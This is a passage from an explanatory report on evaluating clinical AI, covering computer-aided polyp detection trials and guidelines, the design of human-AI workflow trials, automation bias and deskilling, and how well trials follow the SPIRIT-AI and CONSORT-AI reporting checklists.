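Any benefit to patients should be easier to measure in colonoscopy. Removing an adenoma may prevent a cancer from forming, so the benefit should show up as fewer cancers as well as fewer deaths. There are also far more trials. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials, doctors detected at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with CADe and 36.7% without it, or one more patient for every 12 or 13 colonoscopies.

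Computer-aided detection showed no clear gain in finding advanced lesions, the ones most likely to become cancer. An adenoma counts as advanced if it measures at least 10 mm or has certain worrying features under the microscope. *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, 2025) reports that the overall adenoma detection rate rose by 8 percentage points (confidence interval 6 to 10). For advanced adenomas and sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, hard to see and can also become cancer, the rate rose by 2 points (confidence interval 0 to 4).

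Two trials in people with positive stool tests show the contrast more clearly. These people are much more likely than average to have an advanced lesion, so a tool that helped doctors find such lesions would have many chances to do so. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (2023) reports a Spanish trial of 3,213 people. Doctors found advanced lesions in 34.8% of patients with CADe and 34.6% without, and the confidence interval for the ratio, 0.92 to 1.10, makes a large benefit unlikely. Doctors using CADe did find more lesions of 5 mm or smaller. The control group's doctors already had a high detection rate, so doctors who miss more lesions might benefit more from the software. The main funder was Medtronic, which sells a CADe system, and this makes the disappointing result more credible.

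*Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions* (Spada, Cesaro and colleagues, 2026) reports an Italian trial that analysed 1,009 people. The adenoma detection rate was 67.6% with CADe and 59.8% without, but the rates for advanced adenomas were 21.3% and 20.5%. Doctors removed 247 more adenomas in the CADe group than in the other (922 against 675), and 238 of the 247 were accounted for by adenomas of about 5 mm or less.

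### The price of finding them

Guidelines set the date of a patient's next colonoscopy partly by the number and size of the growths the doctor found. A patient with several tiny adenomas may therefore have to return sooner and more often than one whose doctor overlooked them. These extra colonoscopies were the main burden that the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) weighed in its 2025 guideline.

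No trial had measured whether CADe prevents cancer, so the AGA's panel relied on a microsimulation, in which a computer follows a large number of imaginary people year by year. It uses probabilities from earlier studies to determine at random who develops adenomas, whether a colonoscopy finds them, who develops cancer, and who dies of it. The researchers run the simulation with and without the tool and compare the totals.

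Sultan reports that, for every 10,000 people, the model predicted that using CADe would lead to 11 fewer bowel cancers, 2 fewer deaths from bowel cancer, and 635 more people under intensive surveillance. That is about 58 more people under intensive surveillance for each cancer prevented and about 318 for each death prevented. Doctors would have to use CADe on about 900 people to prevent one cancer and on 5,000 to prevent one death.

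These ratios could still be acceptable, because a colonoscopy is unpleasant but bowel cancer is much worse. The larger problem for the panel was the very low certainty of the evidence for the 11 and the 2. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) reported almost the same results in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, which simulated cohorts of 100,000 Europeans in their sixties over ten years. In the cohorts who had a screening colonoscopy, 824 people developed bowel cancer without CADe and 713 with it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 43 fewer cancers per 10,000 people to 21 more. The increase in surveillance, from 26.5% to 32.8% of people, was far more certain.

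The balance also depended on who had the colonoscopy. When people had one only after a positive stool test, the model predicted 5 fewer cancers per 10,000 and 82 more people under surveillance, or about 16 for each cancer prevented. More than half of this group needed surveillance with or without CADe, so finding a few more small adenomas changed the follow-up plan for fewer people. The estimate for cancers was again compatible with no effect.

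A model like this can't show that detecting more adenomas prevents cancer, because the modellers have to assume that link. Hassan and colleagues found that their estimates changed with the assumed effects of screening on cancer risk and of CADe on adenoma detection. An earlier model, from 2022, gave more favourable results. It estimated that CADe increased the reduction in bowel cancer deaths from 48.7% to 52.3% and saved $57 per person, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

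The AGA panel concluded that it could not recommend for or against CADe. A second panel, convened by the BMJ and the MAGIC foundation, collaborated with the AGA group on the systematic review and published its own guideline soon afterwards (The Hospitalist, 2025). This panel made a weak recommendation against using CADe routinely, and accepted that some patients might reasonably choose otherwise (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*).

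So two panels with much the same evidence reached different conclusions, mainly because they disagreed about what to do when a benefit is doubtful and a burden is likely. The BMJ panel took the point of view of an individual patient and judged that a small and very uncertain benefit did not justify a probable increase in colonoscopies. The AGA panel also considered costs and resources, and judged the trade-off too closely balanced to decide. Neither panel disputed that CADe helps doctors find adenomas.

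Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) allows the health service in England to use six CADe products for four years while their makers collect more evidence, including rates of bowel cancer after colonoscopy (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, 2026). NICE's economic analysis estimated that each product had about a 50% chance of being cost-effective.

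### Does adenoma detection predict cancer?

Supporters of CADe can reasonably reply that it should prevent cancer because it raises adenoma detection rates, which predict cancer risk. Researchers have found that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, and that improvements in a doctor's rate are associated with fewer later cancers. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* accordingly calls the adenoma detection rate "an important surrogate outcome".

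The clinical experts who advised NICE doubted that higher detection rates with AI mean that patients are better off. The studies that link detection with later cancer predate AI, when doctors probably raised their detection rates through better technique. A doctor who looks behind more of the bowel's folds will find large adenomas and serrated lesions there as well as small adenomas. CADe can only mark what the camera already shows, so it may raise the detection rate without the thoroughness that made a high rate a good sign.

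The size of the extra adenomas also matters. A NICE expert stated that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into bowel cancer. In the Italian trial, doctors with CADe removed about 4,650 more small adenomas per 10,000 colonoscopies. At 0.1%, that would prevent fewer than five cancers, less than half of the 11 that the AGA's model predicted. The comparison is crude, because the two populations differ and the 0.1% comes from an expert rather than a trial. But it suggests that removing more small adenomas can't alone give patients the protection that a high detection rate used to indicate.

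CADe would be more valuable if it helped doctors find dangerous lesions that they tend to miss. Missed serrated lesions, for example, account for a disproportionate share of cancers after colonoscopy. MDedge describes a British study in which one system, GI Genius, increased detection of sessile serrated lesions and small flat polyps. But Spada and colleagues tested the same system in Italy and found serrated lesions in 18% of patients in both groups. NICE's reviewers pooled the trials of each product separately and found no statistically significant improvement for serrated lesions or advanced adenomas with any of them. Shahnaz Sultan, the lead author of the AGA guideline, said in a press release that AI is "right now" detecting "easy-to-detect lesions" (quoted in Patient Care Online, 2025).

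The most direct evidence on the other side comes from Hong Kong, where Lui, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance findings in high-risk patients after baseline computer-assisted detection colonoscopy*, compared 54 patients whose first colonoscopy used CADe with 108 similar patients whose first colonoscopy did not. At follow-up colonoscopies an average of a little over two years later, none of which used CADe, doctors found advanced adenomas in 11% of the first group and 24% of the second. The researchers think CADe had led doctors to remove small adenomas that would otherwise have grown.

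That may be right, but the study was small and not randomized, and the 11% was only six patients. The matching may also have favoured CADe. Patients could qualify as high-risk if doctors found three or more adenomas at the first colonoscopy, and the study matched the groups on what doctors had found. A patient with three known adenomas after an ordinary colonoscopy probably had others that the doctor missed, whereas a patient with three after CADe may have had only three. The CADe group may therefore have been less prone to adenomas from the start.

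### Waiting for trials that count cancers

It can take years to learn whether patients are better off, as a large trial without AI shows. Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg (2026), in *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality*, followed 84,583 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, a third of whom were invited to have a single colonoscopy. According to AGA's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*, only 42% of those invited had the colonoscopy, but the invited group still had a 19% lower rate of bowel cancer after 13 years.

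The effect on deaths was less clear. HMP Global Learning Network reports that 0.41% of the invited group and 0.47% of the other group died of bowel cancer, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.08). Screening may well have saved lives, but even this trial couldn't confirm it. An effect on deaths will be even harder to establish for software that makes colonoscopy slightly more sensitive.

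One trial of CADe, ACCEPT, is trying to find out whether patients are better off. University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes* describes the trial, which assigns people in European and Japanese screening programmes to colonoscopy with or without AI. Its long-term primary endpoints are bowel cancer and deaths from it. The researchers began in November 2021 and had included 10,000 of a planned total of about 220,000 people by April 2024.

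If half the participants have CADe and the cancer rates for screening colonoscopy in Hassan's model are right, ACCEPT should record about 780 cancers over ten years with CADe and about 900 without. By a rough calculation, the trial would have more than an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. A difference in deaths would be much harder to detect. The AGA's estimate of 2 fewer deaths per 10,000 people would mean about 22 fewer among 110,000. The Scandinavian and Polish figures suggest around 450 to 500 bowel cancer deaths in each group, and with that many, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about half the time.

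## Do the trials test the algorithm or the clinicians working with it?

Most trials of clinical AI randomize patients to a human-AI workflow, so the result depends on the software and on who used it, what they saw and how they were required to respond. This is true even of a trial that counts cancers and deaths, as ACCEPT plans to, because it compares two ways of working.

### Several changes at once

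MASAI changed at least four things at once: how many radiologists read an exam, whether they knew its score, whether they could see marks on it, and whether they had instructions to recall the women at highest risk.

With the marks, radiologists also took a second look at the images, since they first read them unaided, according to Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The same radiologist therefore looked twice at an exam that scored 9, while in the double-reading group another radiologist took the second look.

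Removing a reader probably lowered detection, while the score and the marks probably raised it. The 29% increase in cancers found is the net effect of all these changes. Most of it could have come from the marks, from the extra look, or from radiologists concentrating harder when they expected cancer, and we can't tell which by comparing the two groups.

### How to separate the parts

One solution is a factorial trial, which randomizes each component independently. Suppose one radiologist reads every exam, and the trial randomizes separately whether she sees the score and whether she sees the marks. That makes four groups, shown here with invented detection rates per 1,000 women.

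| | Marks hidden | Marks shown |
|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Score shown | 5.0 | 6.4 |

With the marks, radiologists find 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 women if the score is hidden and 1.4 more if they can see it, so the two components work better together. A trial that compared only radiologists who had neither component with radiologists who had both would find the whole gain of 1.8 but could not show how much each component contributed.

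The drawback of this trial is its size. By the usual formula, it would need about 140,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of the marks, and nearly 1.9 million to detect that the marks help more when the score is visible. Varying the number of readers as well would double the number of groups.

Researchers can also give the comparison group something that resembles the tool. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) examines in detail a 2020 colonoscopy trial in which Wang and colleagues did this. One group had CADe, and the other had a sham program that put alert boxes on bubbles, faeces and folds that looked like polyps. In both groups, a senior observer watched the alerts on a separate monitor and pointed them out to the operating doctor with a laser, so that the doctor wouldn't know which program was running.

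Genin and Grote, philosophers at the University of Tübingen, think this design defeats its purpose. Doctors in the comparison group had to work with misleading laser dots, so CADe may look better than it would against doctors working without them. Genin and Grote also object that the sham exposed patients to unnecessary risk. They are right that a hospital needs a comparison with ordinary care, but the sham arm does answer the narrower question of whether alerts in the right places lead to better detection than alerts in the wrong ones. A third group with no alerts would show how much of the difference came from the sham making detection worse.

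They suggest several alternatives. A person in another room could generate the alerts, so the doctor wouldn't know whether they came from a human or a machine, and a third group could again have no help. The comparison group could instead be supervised by a senior colleague. This would be a hard test because the software would have to beat two clinicians working together. Or every doctor could have the AI, with the number of alerts it gives set at random.

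Trials should also compare some tools with much simpler alternatives. Two early colonoscopy systems made doctors slow down and avoid blind spots, and Genin and Grote remark that a sophisticated stopwatch might have done the same. A mammography trial could likewise send 7% of exams to a second reader but choose them by the woman's age or breast density instead of by the program's score. If radiologists found as many cancers this way, the score would be adding very little.

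A cheaper option is to record how clinicians change their minds. Because MASAI's radiologists looked first without the marks, comparing their verdicts before and after seeing them would show how often the marks changed a verdict. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* did something similar with trainee radiologists and asked them for their reasons. Some changed a rating because the AI pointed to a finding they had overlooked, others because they trusted it more than their own judgement. A trial's detection rate would not distinguish between these reasons. When trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

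### A trial of the algorithm alone

Genin and Grote had only seven completed trials to discuss. In six, the AI helped clinicians, while in the seventh, the childhood cataract trial, a program called CC-Cruiser was tested against them. Five eye clinics in China randomly assigned children aged 14 or under to receive a diagnosis and treatment recommendation from either the program or a senior consultant. According to Veeva's *comparison of artificial intelligent clinic and normal clinic*, a copy of what appears to be the trial's registry entry, experts gave the final diagnosis in both groups, so the program and the consultants were judged by the same standard.

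The program had appeared to do better than doctors in an earlier study on stored cases, but in the clinics it was less accurate than the consultants.

Genin and Grote consider such contests uninformative about the promise of medical AI, because they expect it to assist doctors, not replace them. The cataract trial can't show whether the consultants would have done better with the program's help. But it is the only one of the seven in which no clinician could correct the program's mistakes or ignore its good advice, so its result is the clearest evidence about a model on its own.

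### Blinding, practice and differences between users

A placebo can keep doctors in a drug trial from knowing who had the drug, but radiologists will almost certainly notice a score on the screen. Those who dislike the software may put in less effort when they have it, and enthusiasts may put in more. Genin and Grote also warn of the John Henry effect, in which doctors in the comparison group may try unusually hard to show that they don't need the software, making it look less useful than it is.

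The choice of doctors can matter as much as their attitude. The early trials had many patients but few clinicians. Genin and Grote could give the number of clinicians for five trials, and each had between four and eight. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors and randomly assigns three of them to use the AI throughout. Even if the trial enrolls thousands of patients, the two groups can't have equal numbers of senior doctors, and there is a one-in-ten chance that all three end up in the same group.

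Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to doctors first and then randomizing each patient to care with or without the AI. Each doctor then treats patients in both groups and serves as his or her own control. MASAI did roughly this when its radiologists rolled a die before each session.

That makes the comparison fair for the doctors who took part, but others may respond differently. Genin and Grote cite a study in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with an AI's help. The less experienced ones often deferred to the AI when it contradicted them, even if they had been confident, and they benefited considerably overall. Experienced dermatologists gained little, and when they abandoned a diagnosis they had been confident about, following the AI was usually a mistake.

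Two Scandinavian colonoscopy studies suggest that a doctor's experience doesn't always have the same effect on how much AI helps. Both tested the GI Genius software and counted doctors as experienced after 1,000 colonoscopies. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, experienced doctors found adenomas in 59.9% of patients with the software and 47.3% without it, while inexperienced doctors did not improve significantly. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients with the software and 31.9% before they had it, while experienced doctors did no better with it (26.7% with the software and 28.3% before).

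The contrast could be partly due to chance or the different measures, and the Norwegian study wasn't randomized. Still, a hospital couldn't use either result to predict what its own doctors would gain.

Users also change during a trial. At first they don't know the tool's weaknesses, and the novelty may make them more careful. Later they may use it more skilfully, ignore it, or depend on it too much. Genin and Grote therefore want trials to last longer than a few weeks and to report how the tool's effect changes over time. Even a long trial can't include doctors who have trained with AI from the start, who may never acquire the skill that the trial's participants already had.

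### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

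| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but part of it reflects the help radiologists got from correct suggestions, because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones and not with unaided reading. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, and real products are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. So although the experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, it is poor evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

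Experience may protect readers better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Because the study had only nine readers, one or two experts who were unusually resistant to the AI's findings could account for that result.

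A missing alert can also mislead clinicians. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The woman whose mammogram scored 4 in MASAI could have a cancer missed in the same way, if the one radiologist who read it looked less carefully because the score was low. The trial's interval cancers would include any cancers missed this way, but nobody could tell them from cancers that two readers would also have missed.

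Telling clinicians about the danger may not be enough. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The training may still have reduced the effect, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI.

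The GPT-4 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, points to the opposite failure, in which people get too little from good advice. Physicians scored 74% without the model and 2 points higher with access to it, while the model alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the effect of access ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with a gain close to the model's 18-point lead.

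The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. They didn't test these explanations. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases, so they had limited time to learn to use the model.

### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

Doctors who rely on a tool may do worse when they work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial. The centres introduced CADe in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

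The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall was probably not due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A before-and-after study can't establish what caused a change, because anything else that changed in the same months could also explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for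 37% of patients.

The colonoscopies done with AI are a further reason for doubt. In these, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% before the software arrived. If doctors had only lost some of their unaided skill, we might expect the software to make up for it when they used it. A change in patients would produce a fall both with and without AI, although doctors becoming less attentive all the time could also explain it.

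Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same figures. A trial that compared only the AI days with the AI-free days would find 25.3% against 22.4%, which would be read as a benefit of the software. If exposure to AI had pulled down the lower figure, then trials in which the same doctors work both ways would exaggerate what the software adds. Genin and Grote's advice to make each doctor his or her own control carries this risk. Randomizing whole clinics or doctors would avoid it, but the trial would need many of them to balance experience between the groups.

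MASAI has the same weakness because its radiologists read for both groups. But the late fall in detection under double reading was only about six cancers, which chance easily explains.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, that "deskilling" might be the wrong description. Doctors who can rely on alerts may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. This shift is harmless as long as they keep enough skill to notice when the software fails, so the letter recommends regular practice without AI and separate monitoring of performance with and without it. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to give a definitive answer.

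The Norwegian study is the closest thing to a follow-up. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had CADe, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Among experienced doctors, the share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss of skill is possible, but a relative loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. Inexperienced doctors also showed no loss, but by the last phase they had an average of 17 more months of practice, which could have hidden a loss.

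The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse without AI only while they are still using it on other days, and recover once it is removed. The studies also measured different outcomes. A count of polyps of 5 mm or more would miss a decline confined to tiny adenomas, and the Polish figures for advanced adenomas suggest that the decline there involved less dangerous growths. A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are less convinced, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. To settle this, researchers would have to randomize when doctors start and stop using AI.

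### Adopting a workflow and trusting a model

For a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool, the workflow is the right thing to test. The hospital needs to know whether patients do better when its own staff use the software with instructions and a cut-off, not how much of the benefit comes from the marks. The GPT-4 trial shows that a decision based on the model's accuracy alone could be badly wrong.

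These trials are much weaker evidence that the model itself is reliable, though people also cite them as proof of that. MASAI's radiologists overruled most of the program's highest-risk alarms. If the program had raised more false alarms, the radiologists might have rejected more of them, and the trial's results could have looked much the same.

The program probably contributed something. Without it, the AI group would have had one reader for most exams and a second for an arbitrary few, and nobody would expect that to beat double reading. But even a moderately accurate score could contribute if it made radiologists look harder at the right exams, so we can't infer from this how often the score is wrong.

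MASAI contains some direct evidence about the score, because most of the cancers found were in exams that scored 10. But that pattern did not result from randomization, and cancers in those exams were more likely to be found because a second reader also examined them.

The distinction would matter in practice if a health service proposed to let the program clear exams that score 1 to 7 without a radiologist. In MASAI, a radiologist read every exam with those scores, so removing the radiologist would create a different workflow that would need its own trial. The change could save far more work than MASAI did, and someone might well cite MASAI to support it.

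## What do SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI require researchers to report?

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI are checklists of what researchers should disclose about a trial of an AI tool. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial starts, and CONSORT-AI covers the report they publish afterwards. They require researchers to describe in detail how people work with the tool, which a hospital would need to know to copy the workflow, but not to say which features the model uses.

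SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI appeared on 9 September 2020 as extensions of SPIRIT 2013 and CONSORT 2010, older checklists for trials of any treatment. Neither has legal force. Journals can make compliance a condition of publication, but few do.

### Where the items came from

To develop the checklists, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues searched a US trial registry in May 2019 and found 316 trials of AI, only seven of which had published results (*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, 2020). They drew up 29 candidate items from those seven trials, an earlier review and expert advice. Twenty-six of the items suited both checklists, and the other three suited only the checklist for trial reports.

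They then surveyed 103 people, including clinicians, statisticians, journal editors, regulators and patients, who rated the candidates and proposed 12 more. In January 2020, 31 of these people met in Birmingham and voted on each item, keeping those with at least 80% support. For protocols, this process reduced the 26 candidates and 12 additions to 15 items (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). For trial reports, it reduced 41 candidates to 14 items. Part of the reduction came from merging items.

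The CONSORT-AI item on poor-quality data received only 77% support in the first vote, then passed with 97% after the group reworded it.

### What the items tell a reader

Researchers must state the tool's intended use, its users and its place in the patient's care. The same program could replace a clinician, assist one or settle a disagreement between two, and a reader who isn't told which could mistake evidence about one role for evidence about another.

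The report must also state the software's version, whether earlier studies used the same version, and whether the software changed during the trial. A hospital needs this information to know whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested.

Several items concern the model's inputs. Researchers must report any minimum standard that an image or record had to meet, how they obtained and selected the inputs, and what they did with poor or missing ones. Suppose a program detects 90% of cancers on the images it can process, but the researchers excluded blurred images, which contain 10% of all cancers. In a clinic that accepts every patient, the program alone would detect only 81% of cancers, but a reader who didn't know about the exclusions would expect 90%. Exclusions narrow the group of patients to whom the result applies, and those made after randomization can also make the trial's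 two groups differ.

Some tools need a person to prepare the input, as when a pathologist chooses which region of a slide the software will analyse. Researchers must describe what users did and what expertise they needed. Otherwise a hospital can't judge whether its own staff would get the same results, and after a mistake nobody can tell whether the user or the software was at fault.

Two other items cover the tool's output and how it contributed to decisions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the probability of skin cancer, where patients have surgery if the estimate is above 80%. If the report left out the 80% threshold, a clinic might operate at 50% and still expect the trial's results. Researchers must also report where decisions departed from the plan.

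Researchers must describe any analysis of the tool's errors, or justify not having done one. An error analysis helps readers judge when, and for which patients, the tool is unsafe. Researchers must also state whether and how others can obtain the tool or its code, so readers know whether an independent team could repeat the trial or examine the model.

SPIRIT-AI requires much the same information in the trial protocol, along with any existing evidence for the tool, published or not. A protocol is valuable mainly because researchers write it before they know the results. If the protocol sets a cut-off of 80% and the report uses 70%, readers can ask whether the researchers changed it to get a better result.

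### The checklist applied to MASAI

Published accounts of MASAI cover most of these points, including the software's role, the brand of mammography machine, the number of radiologists and what happened to exams the software couldn't process. They also give the software version, so readers can tell that the later experiment with an artificial breast tested different software.

The radiologists overruled most of the program's highest-risk alarms, a detail that belongs under the item on decisions. A reader who knew only the radiologists' instructions would think the program influenced recalls much more than it did.

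Researchers can satisfy the item on access without giving anyone access. For a commercial product such as Transpara, they only have to state the restrictions.

A good error analysis for MASAI would start with the roughly 82 women in the AI group who had interval cancers. It would give each woman's score, whether the program had marked the spot, and whether a radiologist looking back at the image could see a cancer there. That would separate cancers the program missed from those it marked but a radiologist dismissed, and from those that weren't visible. But CONSORT-AI doesn't specify this, and researchers can comply without an error analysis if they justify leaving it out.

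### No item on the model's features

Even if a trial report covered every item fully, the woman whose mammogram scored 4 could learn from it only which version of the tool produced her score and how the radiologist was meant to use it. The report would not include which features of her image led to the score.

A few items come close to requiring researchers to report which features the model uses. Researchers must name the type of model, but "convolutional neural network" describes a vast number of models. If the tool displays a heat map of the pixels that most influenced its answer, they must report the map as an output, but they don't have to test whether it is accurate. Other people could investigate the features if the maker allowed access to the code.

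CONSORT 2010 has the same omission for drugs. It requires researchers to explain a trial's rationale but has no item on how a drug works. The checklists exist to make trials understandable and repeatable, and someone can repeat a trial of an opaque model by running the same version in the same way. That is why the philosophers Ratti and Zuchowski could draw on the checklists in the debate over whether good outcomes are enough to justify trusting an opaque model.

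The item on errors partly fills the gap. Cruz Rivera and colleagues explain that it arose from safety concerns, because AI systems can make mistakes that people can't easily detect or explain. For example, an invisible change to an image can alter the result.

Suppose a program misses 50 cancers, and 30 of them are on images from one type of scanner, which took only a fifth of all the images. If cancers were equally common on all the scanners and the type of scanner made no difference to the program, we would expect about ten of the missed cancers to be on those images. A reader would have good reason to suspect that the program responds to something about that scanner, even without knowing what. Liu and colleagues also encourage researchers to compare error rates between groups of patients, though the checklist doesn't require it.

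An error analysis can only cover known errors. In screening, most women with a low score never have a biopsy, so some errors are discovered years later or never. The analysis also reveals little about correct answers, which a model could reach for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. Researchers also choose what counts as an error, from a small drop in accuracy to a failure to produce any output.

### Good reporting and good design

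A badly designed trial can meet every reporting requirement. Suppose researchers test a polyp detector on 40 patients at one hospital, have its developers perform the colonoscopies, and count only tiny polyps. Even if they reported every item, their result would provide almost no evidence about whether patients benefit, though readers could at least see the weaknesses. Similarly, a complete description of the sham alerts in the Chinese colonoscopy trial lets readers debate whether the comparison was fair, but doesn't settle the question.

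Cruz Rivera and colleagues state that their guidance doesn't prescribe how to run a trial. Few other checklists for clinical AI set demanding standards of evidence. López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* and found that most were reporting guidelines. Only 11.4% met the reviewers' standard for rigour, which included testing a model on independent data and considering the study's design.

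Related guidelines cover other kinds of study. DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use of decision-support tools with real patients, TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or validate prediction models, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.

### How far do published trials comply?

Overall compliance looks high, but trial reports often omit the items most needed to link a result to a particular piece of software. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 trial reports published from 2022 to April 2026, nearly all of them on language models.

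| What researchers should report | Martindale and colleagues (65 trials) | Ko and colleagues (74 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and users | 98% | 80% |
| Software version | 20% | 23% |
| Minimum standard for inputs | 74% | 4% |
| How they obtained and selected inputs | 97% | 12% |
| Handling of poor or missing inputs | 63% | 0% |
| Users' role and expertise in handling inputs | 97% | 34% |
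| How outputs contributed to decisions | 100% | 51% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36% |
| Access to the tool or code | 42% | 42% |

The median trial in the earlier review complied with 90% of the full checklist, which combines the 14 AI items with 37 general ones. But a trial could omit the version, the handling of bad inputs and the access statement and still score 94% (48 out of 51). The 77% for error analysis overstates how many trials reported one, because Martindale and colleagues counted an item as satisfied if it didn't apply to the trial. They note that relatively few trials reported such an analysis.

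The lower figures in the second column don't show that reporting has got worse, because Ko and colleagues scored more strictly. They turned the guideline's explanations into detailed questions, including eight on poor-quality inputs, and counted an item only if the report answered every question that applied. With partial credit, the score for obtaining and selecting inputs rises from 12% to 46%, but the score for poor or missing inputs reaches only 5%.

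Some items also fit language models badly. Researchers can define a blurred X-ray in advance, but it's much harder to define a poor question from a patient typing to a chatbot. Even a version number may not identify the tool, since "GPT-4" has referred to several models that perform differently. CONSORT-AI also has no item for the standing instructions a model receives, which only 20 of the 74 reports disclosed, or for temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Both affect the output. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency cases. As they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the average number of different diagnoses per case rose from 4.5 to 26.25.

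All 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the tool's output contributed to decisions, compared with 6 of the 38 reports on tools for patients and the public. The gap is worrying because people without medical training are less likely to notice a bad answer.

Reporting is also incomplete in primary care trials. According to Ko and colleagues, who cite Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, 65% of applicable items were adequately reported.

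Wider use of the checklist would probably improve reporting, but not of every item. Researchers reported using CONSORT-AI in only 10 of the 65 earlier trials. Median compliance in those 10 was 96%, compared with 84% in trials that mentioned no guideline, though careful researchers may be more likely to use one. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it. Among the language-model trials, reports that cited CONSORT-AI were no more likely to state the model version.

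SPIRIT-AI can help readers only if they can see a trial's protocol, and just 31% of the trials in Martindale and colleagues' review gave full access to theirs.

### The 2025 revisions

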